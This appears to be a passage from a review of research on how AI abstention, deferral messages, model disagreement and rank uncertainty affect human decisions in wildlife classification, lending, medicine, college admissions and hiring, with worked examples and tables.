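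The wildlife model was wrong about 42% of the photographs it deferred. For a system like that, abstaining is better under the first assumption, but showing the predictions is better under the second. The 7-point loss is uncertain and may be smaller in easier cases, so the 71% is only an illustration. But it shows how a simulation could lead people to choose a system that makes decisions worse.

The setting was also artificial, because clinicians read descriptions online instead of seeing patients and could not order another test. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from the baseline, but not the differences between the two AI groups.

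### Withholding the whole prediction

Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message made people more accurate. In their online study, 198 people each looked at 80 photographs and judged whether each one contained an animal. The system had deferred on all of the photographs, and the researchers picked them so that the model was right about exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The first row of the table gives the reported accuracies, and the second gives figures derived from the paper's averages.

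| | No mention of deferral | "AI model deferred" |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction hidden** | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| **Prediction shown** | about 56.5% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. The clinicians also rated cases with abstentions as slightly more difficult, but they did not become more accurate.

One likely reason for the contrast is that the photographs involved a single question. When the system abstained, it showed no other prediction that could distract participants or make the missing one look like a "no". The baselines also differed. The clinicians judged their first three patients before hearing about any AI, whereas participants in the wildlife study knew throughout that an AI was involved, so their 58.4% does not measure how people decide without AI.

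Showing the prediction lowered accuracy because wrong predictions had more influence than right ones. Participants' accuracy fell 8.7 points when the model was wrong and rose only 5.1 points when it was right. They already agreed with the model about most of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could change few answers. At these rates, showing predictions would help only if the model were right more than 63% of the time.

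Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in other tasks or with people of different expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the survey also did better when they saw that the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to show whether experts in general would.

### An unusual mix of cases

Abstention also changes which cases reach the human, because a model tends to be least certain about the kinds of cases that are rarest in its training data. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred a tenth of all X-rays to a human, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung.

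The researchers then asked whether a lopsided mix affects people's accuracy. They had 226 participants sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some saw an even mix, and others saw a set in which 90% of the images were of one type. Participants did worse on whichever type was common. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix but 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

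Pesenti and colleagues think that a long run of identical answers made participants doubt themselves and switch to a wrong answer, as students do in a multiple-choice test when too many answers seem to be "B". This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. The participants were laypeople who did not know what mix of answers to expect and never learned whether they were right. One remedy the researchers propose is telling staff who handle deferred cases that the mix may be uneven.

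### Who gets fewer predictions

Using the same abstention rule for everyone can affect some groups far more than others. In an invented example, 60% of the loan applicants in each of two groups would repay. Applicants in the first group have long credit histories that help the model tell them apart, so it gives half of them a 90% chance of repaying and the other half 30%. Applicants in the second group have short histories that barely distinguish them, so the model gives them all 60%. The scores are calibrated in both groups. If the system withholds predictions with entropy above 0.9 bits, it shows every prediction for the first group and none for the second.

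Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can happen in lending because past discrimination has left some groups with incomplete credit records. They expect a similar problem with reoffending scores for women and ethnic minorities, whom the training data often under-represent. A model's entropy can also be too high for one group because the model is poorly calibrated for that group, which a developer could correct.

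But thin data do not always produce high entropy. If 95% of both groups repaid, the model would give everyone with a short history a score of 95%. The entropy of that score is only 0.29 bits, so the system would treat these applicants as clear cases even though it had very little data on each of them.

Abstaining may not make the remaining predictions more accurate. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that it can lower accuracy for some groups, or fail to improve it much, when a model's confidence is misleading for those groups. Suppose a model makes predictions about 100 people in a small group, and gets 33 of its 50 low-confidence predictions right but only 27 of its 50 high-confidence ones. Withholding the low-confidence predictions lowers the accuracy of what the human sees from 60% to 54%.

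### A warning instead of a blank

Sargeant and colleagues compare abstention with what they call selective friction, in which the system uses the same entropy limit but shows every prediction and adds a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. In the invented example, a loan officer with a 50% decision threshold would still see that an applicant with a short history has a 60% chance of repaying, which favours approval. With abstention, the officer would not have that information.

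Sargeant and colleagues argue that friction is also easier to defend under British discrimination law. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that might apply. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. They think an entropy limit is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because entropy depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

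Abstention could fall into the second category. If applicants from one ethnic group more often have short credit histories, the system will send them to manual review more often, where they wait longer and the outcome depends more on which loan officer they get. The lender's aim of avoiding mistakes is legitimate, but it would also have to show that no less discriminatory method would work. It could have recalibrated the model, set different limits for different groups or used a flag. Friction is more likely to count as proportionate because it keeps everyone in the same process.

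The argument is stronger for lending than for criminal justice. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that judges normally sentence people unaided, so a defendant without a score is sentenced as every defendant was before scores existed. This is a disadvantage only if the scores improve sentencing. However, public bodies have an additional duty to investigate possible discrimination. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof of bias. A police force that buys a system with abstentions or flags would therefore be wise to check which groups receive them most often.

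Sargeant and colleagues worry most about an applicant whom the model favours but flags as uncertain, because a prejudiced loan officer can treat the flag as a reason to refuse. In support, they claim that most lenders override scores badly, but the study they cite is the one of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, so it is weak evidence about lenders. A flag may also have no effect. Since 2016, Wisconsin courts have had to attach written warnings to reports from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool and tend to stay close to a number they have seen.

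They did not run an experiment, and they leave open whether friction leads to better decisions. The closest evidence comes from the wildlife study, where some participants saw a prediction together with a note that the AI had deferred. They were right about 59% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw only the prediction and 61.9% for those who saw only the note. Showing both is easier to defend in law than showing only the note, but it was less accurate. However, the predictions in that study were no better than a coin toss, so hiding them removed no useful information, whereas hiding a 60% chance of repayment would remove some evidence, though weak.

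### Abstention and fairness in a simulation

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found less reason to worry about fairness. They used records of emergency visits at hospitals in Nashville and Boston to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and at discharge which would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, identified predictions that were probably wrong or uncertain, and the system withheld them.

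The clinicians' own judgments came from the records, and a computer simulated their reactions to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed their judgments only when the AI rated a patient as being in more danger than they had. In those cases, they always changed their judgments if the patient was elderly, had many illnesses, took many medicines, or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time otherwise. The table shows how well each arrangement ranked patients in Nashville, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

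| | Triage | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| AI alone | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Clinicians shown every prediction | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Clinicians with some predictions withheld | 0.77–0.78 | 0.91 |

Withholding predictions helped at discharge, where clinicians were better than the AI, and did harm at triage, where the AI was better. An auditor that looks only at the AI's errors can miss this, because even a doubtful prediction may be better than the clinician's own.

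To measure fairness, the researchers compared white patients with others, men with others, and patients under 50 with older ones. For each pair of groups, they averaged the difference in how often decision-makers caught patients who had the bad outcome and the difference in how often they raised false alarms. If decision-makers caught 80% of such patients in one group and 70% in the other, with false alarm rates of 20% and 26%, the measure would be (10 + 6)/2 = 8 points. With a realistic AI, withholding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. But where clinicians were better than the AI, they were at least as fair working alone.

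The simulated clinicians went back to their recorded decisions whenever the system withheld a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether real clinicians do the same. If real clinicians miss more treatments when a prediction is withheld, a group with more withheld predictions will go untreated more often, and that effect could not appear in this simulation.

### Choosing by the effect on the human

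A system could instead decide what to show by predicting how the human will respond. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose such a rule. They collect decisions about the same cases from people who saw the AI's prediction and from others who did not, and train models to estimate how often each group goes wrong in cases of a given kind. The value of showing the prediction is then

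value = error rate without the prediction − error rate with it.

The system shows the predictions with the highest positive values, up to a limit the designer sets. An uncertain prediction can still have a high value if people do even worse without it, and a confident one can have no value if people would have got the case right anyway.

In two experiments, participants who received predictions by this rule did about as well as, or better than, participants who chose when to see one, depending on the task. The researchers suspect that people follow a prediction less readily when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

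A hospital that used this rule could also account for the effect of the deferral message by showing "the model defers to you" to the clinicians who did not get a prediction while it collected their decisions. Their error rate would then include their reaction to the message. The hospital would need to know the right answer in each case, which courts and lenders could know only for the people they had released or approved.

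## Two equally accurate models, two scores: a field experiment in college admissions

Users can tell when a system withholds a prediction, but an ordinary score doesn't show whether an equally accurate model would have scored the same person quite differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this disagreement between models affects real decisions. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. When officers saw the higher of an applicant's two scores, the applicant was an estimated 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could be due to chance.

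### What the officers saw

The university used to sort applications by SAT and ACT scores. When the pandemic made those tests optional, it turned to models that use the application form to predict whether the university will admit an applicant. Officers see only the applicant's decile, where 1 is the tenth of applicants with the lowest predicted chance of admission and 10 is the tenth with the highest.

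Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, explain why officers see deciles instead of probabilities. The model lacks the recommendation letters and transcripts that officers have, so a predicted chance of 90% may be right for a group of applicants without being right for any one of them. Unlike the lenders' above-or-below signal, the deciles are meant to keep officers from reading too much into the model.

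Officers don't use a score cut-off to admit or reject anyone. The score mainly affects the order in which they read applications, because they start with the top two deciles. A seasonal reader and then a member of the permanent staff review each application, according to *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* by Lee, Harvey and colleagues. Officers add good candidates to the class as they read, so the class may be full before they reach equally good applicants further down.

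### How one applicant gets two scores

Both models used the same method and the same facts about applicants. Model 1 was trained on the 2020–21 admissions cycle, and Model 2 on that cycle and the one before. On the standard ranking scale, where 0.5 is chance, Model 1 scored 0.87 and Model 2 scored 0.88 for 2020–21 applicants left out of training. For the next cycle's early applicants, they scored 0.81 and 0.82.

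Despite this, the two models put 73.2% of the applicants in different deciles, about two deciles apart on average. They disagreed least about the strongest and weakest applicants and most about those in the middle. An officer who saw a 6 could not tell that the other model had produced an 8.

Comparing two models shows only part of the uncertainty. For the paper on affirmative action, researchers retrained one model 1,000 times on resampled data from past applicants and checked which applicants ranked in the top fifth each time. Only 9% of applicants were in the top fifth in at least 97.5% of the models, and 60% were outside it just as consistently. For the other 31%, the result depended on the sample. So in any one model, more than half of the applicants in the top fifth were there partly by chance.

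The two models in the admissions experiment were trained on data from different years, so their disagreement may reflect a shift in the university's priorities as well as chance. Any institution that retrains its model as new data arrive will face the same mix of causes.

### Why the university could randomise

Lee and colleagues randomised the choice of model, which the university would otherwise have made once for everybody. Neither model was clearly better, since Model 2 was slightly more accurate in tests but its older data might have gone out of date. The study therefore avoided deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants, which would be unethical when a university place is at stake. An ethics board approved the study, and senior admissions staff helped to plan it.

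The researchers acknowledge that the design had a real consequence for applicants whose displayed score was the less favourable of the two. But the university could not have avoided this by choosing one model. Each model gave the lower score to about half of the applicants they disagreed about, so either choice would have put about as many people at a disadvantage. Using a single model might also have been less even-handed. Model 2 scored first-generation students and under-represented minorities about half a decile higher on average, so using Model 1 alone would have lowered both groups' average scores.

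### Measuring the effect of the displayed score

Stronger applicants score higher and also get in more often, so comparing applicants with high and low displayed scores would not reveal the score's influence. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but the same pattern would appear if no officer ever looked at a score, because the models predict the university's own decisions. Lee and colleagues nevertheless interpret the pattern as evidence that the scores are consequential inputs.

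Their measure, which they call algorithmic sensitivity, compares the two possible displays for the same applicant. For an applicant whose scores differ, let Y(H) be 1 if the university would admit them when officers see the higher score, and 0 if it would not. Let Y(L) be the same for the lower score. Then

sensitivity = average of Y(H) − Y(L) over all applicants whose scores differ.

We can't observe how officers would have decided on the same applicant under both scores. But officers saw one of the two scores at random, so applicants shown with their higher score were otherwise comparable to those shown with their lower one. The researchers calculated the difference in admission rates between these groups, separately for applicants the first model scored higher and applicants the second model scored higher. They then averaged the two differences, weighting each by its number of applicants.

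| Which model scored the applicant higher | Applicants | Admission rate, higher score shown | Admission rate, lower score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Both directions | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 (0.33) |

The measure includes every way the score can affect the decision. It would count, for example, a higher score that helped only because officers read the file before the class filled up. It also does not require anyone to know which applicants deserved a place. But without an agreed right answer to compare the officers' decisions with, the experiment cannot measure selective reliance.

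### How large an effect could remain

The 95% interval for the overall estimate runs from −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Even a one-point effect would matter, because the university admitted only 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score. The estimate of 0.42 points is a relative increase of about 11%, and the upper limit is an increase of about 27%. The display would have made a net difference to about 60 of the 14,305 applicants at the central estimate and about 150 at the upper limit, compared with about 1,060 people admitted in total.

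Even if admissions officers had followed the score completely, its effect might have been small. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of applicants in decile 6 and 4% of those in decile 8 normally get in. If officers relied only on the displayed decile, showing decile 8 instead of decile 6 would raise an applicant's chance by only 2 percentage points, and an effect of 0.42 points would be about a fifth of the maximum.

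Lee and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis for applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who get in more often. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but the underlying admission rates give about +0.5, with a standard error of about 1, so the reported sign is wrong. The interval extends to about 2.4 points, and the admission rate with the lower score is 9%, so this check is also consistent with a relative effect of about a quarter.

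The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of about 0.9 points. To detect a true effect of 0.42 points as reliably, the researchers would need about five times as many applicants. Estimates for smaller groups are even less certain. For under-represented minorities, the estimate was 1.6 points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 4.0.

### Larger disagreements

If the displayed score influenced officers, a gap of four deciles between the two models' scores should have a larger effect than a gap of one. Lee and colleagues found no such trend and concluded that the few significant results were probably noise. But their breakdown by gap has the wrong sign wherever Model 1 gave the higher score. For example, it lists an effect of −3.7 points for a gap of three deciles, although 5.3% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw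 the lower one. The table below corrects the signs and combines the cases where Model 1 gave the higher score with those where Model 2 did.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

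When gaps of two to six deciles are combined, the admission rate rises from about 3.1% to 4.2%, an effect of +1.1 points with a standard error of 0.4. This would be hard to attribute to chance if the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, but they had not. The result also depends on where the grouping starts. If it starts at a gap of three instead, the effect is +1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, which is no longer significant.

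The row for five deciles is another reason for caution. The university admitted 1 of 230 applicants when officers saw the higher score and 11 of 232 when they saw the lower one. Officers had no obvious reason to reward a high score at a gap of three deciles and punish it at a gap of five, so chance probably produced at least one of these results. The corrected figures are weak evidence that officers responded to larger differences, but they also make it harder to support Lee and colleagues' claim that decisions were largely unaffected by the choice of model.

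### Careful judgment or disregard

If the true effect is close to zero, officers may have considered the score but found the letters, essays and transcripts more informative. They may instead have used it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same, which would be a sensible way to read a coarse signal. Or they may have ignored it. Lee and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish officers who gave the score little weight from those who used it but discounted modest differences.

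Admissions officers would not necessarily be wrong to disregard the score. The models used only facts from the application, and an officer who reads the whole file has those facts and more. For that officer, the score is mostly a forecast of what colleagues would have decided from part of the same evidence. The bail judges and child-welfare screeners who overrode their scores also had extra information, but their tools used statistical links to later outcomes, and the admissions models did not try to predict such outcomes.

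The average could also be near zero because officers reacted in opposite ways, which separate estimates for each officer would test. Or the score might have swayed the seasonal readers before the permanent staff corrected them. The researchers could not have seen this because they analysed only final admissions, but the first reader's ratings would test it.

The university could test whether officers consider the score before using their own judgment, or simply ignore it, by hiding it for a random group of applications and recording how long officers spend on each file. If neither decisions nor reading times changed, the officers had probably been ignoring the score. The reading times would also show whether a high score led officers to spend longer on a file, even when the decision stayed the same. The 2023 paper called for a randomised trial of the model's full effect on admissions. The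 2026 experiment does not provide one, because officers saw a score for every applicant.

Another useful test would be to show officers a score that is badly wrong. An officer who discounts small differences should still be surprised by a 2 on an outstanding application and check the file again, while one who ignores scores would not react. Using old applications would avoid harming any applicants. Bastedo, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Admitting Students in Context*, had officers at eight universities re-read past applications, some with a dashboard of data about the applicant's school and neighbourhood. At colleges that assess the whole applicant, officers recommended more disadvantaged students when they had the dashboard, so admissions officers respond to some displayed data. However, even without the dashboard, they treated these students more favourably than the original decisions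 had. Taking part in the study seems to have changed their behaviour, which could also happen in a test of scores.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Because the researchers knew the correct mark, they could identify undue deference, which was not possible in the admissions experiment.

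### When people can see the disagreement

The admissions officers saw only one decile per file and did not know which model had produced it, so they never learned that the models disagreed. The experiment therefore measures how much arbitrary variation in the scores affected the decisions. It doesn't show how officers would respond to a stated uncertainty, such as "6 from one model, 8 from another".

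*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) did show people the disagreement between AIs. Its 348 online participants made predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone earned more than $50,000. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of the 50 test cases for its task, but the AIs were wrong about different people.

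Participants were more accurate with a small panel of AIs than with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. Participants felt less pressure to conform when one AI disagreed with the rest, but wide disagreement confused them and made them rely on the AIs less appropriately.

A panel also gives better advice than a single AI, so the gain from a panel does not show that seeing the disagreement helped. If three AIs that are each right 70% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 78% of the time. A group that saw only the majority's answer would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include one. The AIs also probably disagreed most about the hardest cases, which could explain some of the confusion.

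*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an earlier experiment with second opinions, found that when those opinions agreed with the AI less often, people became more sceptical of the AI's advice but no better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice. They accepted less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the correct advice.

A system with a decision threshold could report only the disagreements that cross it, such as scores of 6 and 8 when the threshold is 7. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the response to a disagreement, such as resolving ambiguous cases in the person's favour, should depend on where the disagreement falls relative to the threshold. The university had no such threshold, so its officers would have needed another way to tell which disagreements deserved a second look.

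## Uncertain rankings of job candidates

Employers often use AI to rank applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top of the list. The list doesn't show whether number 50 is clearly better than number 51 or whether their order is close to arbitrary. This matters because people who screen applicants often choose the candidates an AI recommends, even when its advice is biased or wrong. A prototype from IBM and the hiring platform Workable replaces the fixed order with the probability of each rank, but nobody has tested whether it changes decisions.

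### Biased advice about equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online participants chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. One candidate was clearly unqualified. The other four were about equally qualified, and their names and student societies indicated that two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group by two to one.

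Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, basing its moderate bias on preferences they had measured in three real language models or on the reverse of those preferences. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants' choices favoured the white candidates.

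| Recommendations | AI, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately anti-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severely anti-white | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

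Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations when its bias was moderate. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations slightly less closely. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for high-paid jobs, participants favoured those candidates about 45 percentage points less often.

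Following the AI was not unreasonable for an individual participant. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, and the recommendation was as good a tiebreaker as any. They also saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set of advice, too few to reveal a pattern. But if thousands of recruiters break ties with the same biased tool, they will systematically exclude one group. An uncertainty estimate could help by showing employers that the candidates are tied, so that they can choose a fairer tiebreaker.

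### Wrong advice about unequal candidates

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) showed 694 French professionals who help to select staff two résumés and an advertisement for a human resources manager. One candidate fitted the job well and the other was significantly less suitable, which gave participants a reason to reject bad advice. Some participants received no advice. The others received a recommendation, either right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human expert.

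| Advice | Ranked the unsuitable candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Correct, from the algorithm | about 32% |
| Wrong, from the algorithm | 55.4% |
| Correct, from the expert | about 26% |
| Wrong, from the expert | 40.0% |

The two figures for correct advice follow from the overall results that the researchers report. Wrong advice did far more harm than correct advice did good. As in the wildlife study, correct advice could change fewer decisions, but that explains only some of the gap, because wrong advice changed the decisions of about 31% of the people who would otherwise have chosen well, while correct advice changed those of only about 11% of the people who would otherwise have chosen badly.

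Participants nevertheless rated the expert as more trustworthy than the algorithm, so asking recruiters how much they trust a tool may not reveal how much it influences them. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that some participants thought the algorithm had detected something they had missed. More experienced recruiters were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice. Each participant made only one choice, though. More than a third chose badly without any advice, so the difference between the résumés may not have been obvious.

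In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants with advice from an AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one that ignored gender and nationality. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had.

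The study's design may explain some of the contrast, because these participants stated their own preferences before they saw any applicants, and they could see from the AI's grades for each characteristic where its judgments differed from their own. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI, which a good uncertainty estimate should provide.

Overriding the advice also has risks. Carrier Management (2015) reports a study of more than 300,000 hires in low-skill service jobs, such as call-centre work, at 15 companies. The researchers compared how long people stayed in their jobs and concluded that managers chose worse candidates than those an algorithm recommended based on job test results.

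### Better advice and less effort

Recruiters may also follow an AI because checking its advice takes effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a software engineering job. Their only task was to identify candidates above a certain level of mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants were above that level.

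He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
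| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point to a recruiter, and careful reading always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2 points. Reading is then worth 0.8 points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it without reading is worth only 0.75 points on average, so the recruiter reads every application and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85 points, so the recruiter stops reading and gets 15% of the decisions wrong.

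The evidence that the better AI reduced effort is stronger than the evidence that it led to worse decisions. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which is very unlikely to be chance, although they did not click on significantly more of the information. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better by about 0.2 points on a second measure, a scale from 1 to 10 that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

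Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better by copying it. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. For example, the better one was said to have made "a few" mistakes and the worse one "some", which may have affected recruiters' effort. He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate.

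Dell'Acqua does not report selective reliance, but his figures allow a rough calculation. To reach the accuracy in the table, recruiters with the 85% AI must have overridden about 8 of its 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of its 85 correct ones in every 100 cases. Recruiters with the 75% AI must have overridden about 24 of 25 wrong ones and 23 of 75 correct ones. Such remarkable selectivity is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI misjudged 28% of applicants and, according to the instructions, the AI's mistakes were on close calls. The published rates of following the AI's recommendations may not have been measured in the same way for every group.

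These recruiters knew how accurate the AI was overall but not which recommendations were doubtful. Suppose the AI with 85% accuracy assesses 100 applicants, and is right about 95% of 75 of them and 55% of the other 25. A recruiter who knows only the overall accuracy may follow it every time and get 85 decisions right. One who knows which 25 are doubtful can read just those applications carefully. If the recruiter is right about 72% of them, the same rate as recruiters without AI, the total rises to 89. This assumes that the doubtful applicants are no harder than average for a human to judge, and that the recruiter thinks the extra reading is worth the effort.

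### From a list to the probability of each rank

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, describe a way to identify doubtful candidates without access to the inner workings of the hiring model. It has four steps:

1. Hide randomly chosen features of a candidate's profile and ask the model for a new score. Repeat this many times to get a range of scores for each candidate.
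2. Draw one score at random from each candidate's range and rank the candidates by these scores.
3. Repeat the draw many times, and count how often each candidate takes each rank. These frequencies are the rank probabilities.
4. Calculate each candidate's expected rank, which is the average over all the draws, and the entropy of their ranks.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are a candidate's probabilities of coming first, second and so on, then

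expected rank = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …).

As with the abstention rules, higher entropy means less certainty, in this case about a candidate's rank. In an invented example with three candidates, the model scores Ana 90, Ben 80 and Chloe 62. Hiding features gives each of them three equally likely scores.

| | Scores | First | Second | Third | Expected rank | Entropy |
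|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 90, 70, 50 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 1.58 bits |
| **Ben** | 80, 79, 78 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.33 | 0.92 bits |
| **Chloe** | 62, 61, 60 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 2.67 | 0.92 bits |

Ana ranks first if her score is 90, second if it is 70 and third if it is 50. The ordinary list puts her first, while the new method puts Ben first and marks Ana as the most uncertain candidate, as a cue for the recruiter to read her application closely.

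The method measures how much a score depends on particular facts, not how likely the score is to be wrong. If Ana's score falls to 50 only when the system hides her engineering degree, she is not a weaker candidate, because she has the degree. Ranking by expected rank could therefore penalise someone with one outstanding qualification, such as a self-taught programmer with a single impressive project. Rescoring with one model also cannot measure disagreement between models, which the admissions experiment examined.

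### A thousand candidates, mostly tied

Nair and colleagues applied the method to real job descriptions and anonymised profiles from the hiring platform. Each job had 1,000 candidates, and they assumed a recruiter would see 50. The ranges of possible ranks overlapped so much that most candidates were indistinguishable, and the strongest formed clusters instead of a clear order.

For 16 jobs, the researchers compared the top 50 on the ordinary list with the top 50 by expected rank. Based on their similarity scores, the lists shared a median of 13 names. They shared 41 names for a pharmaceutical warehouse associate job and none for a business development and sponsorships manager job. Two random lists of 50 from the same 1,000 people would share two or three names on average.

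This shows that the choice of method largely determines who reaches the recruiter, but it doesn't show which list is better. To test that, the researchers simulated candidates whose true order they knew and added random noise to the scores. Ranking by average rank recovered the true order much better than ranking by a single noisy score. But the simulated scores scattered around each candidate's true value, so averaging them was bound to help. With a real candidate, hiding features produces scores that scatter around the model's assessment, and averaging them can't correct errors in that assessment.

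If many candidates are tied, a recruiter still has to decide whom to interview. *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets* (2026) proposes choosing a group large enough to contain all the truly best candidates with a stated probability, such as 95%. In the small example, a group meant to contain the single best candidate would include Ana and Ben but not Chloe. In a pool of 1,000 mostly tied candidates, the group might be too large to interview. The employer would then need to gather more information, such as by giving a short work test, or hold a lottery among the tied candidates.

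### Uncertainty mistaken for a fault in the candidate

The prototype lets recruiters switch between the ordinary list and one ordered by expected rank. In the second view, a separate table shows candidates with high entropy, and recruiters can choose how many of them to see. Nair and colleagues presented the prototype at a half-day workshop to 30 people, including recruiters, other human resources staff and policymakers.

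The participants liked the general idea, but one warned that recruiters might attribute the model's uncertainty to the candidate. A person listed in a separate table of uncertain candidates can look like a risky hire, even though the model just cannot rank them reliably. The researchers say they could fix this by showing candidates from both tables together. Participants also said that recruiters usually have little time for detailed reviews and would probably need training to use the tool.

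Treating uncertainty as a fault would be especially harmful at the screening stage, where it can be a reason to interview someone. Suppose an employer hires people whose ability is at least 70 on some scale, and an interview reveals a candidate's true ability. One candidate is certainly a 65, and another is equally likely to be a 45 or an 85, so both have an expected ability of 65. Only the second is worth interviewing, because there is a 50% chance that they are good enough to hire. A recruiter who counts uncertainty against candidates will prefer the first or reject both.

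Nair and colleagues built the prototype partly to help people with non-traditional backgrounds, whom ordinary rankings tend to place too low. If these candidates appear in the uncertain table more often and recruiters avoid that table, the display will hurt them more than others. One comment at a workshop does not show how common the misreading is, but an experiment could measure it by showing recruiters the same résumé with and without the uncertain label.

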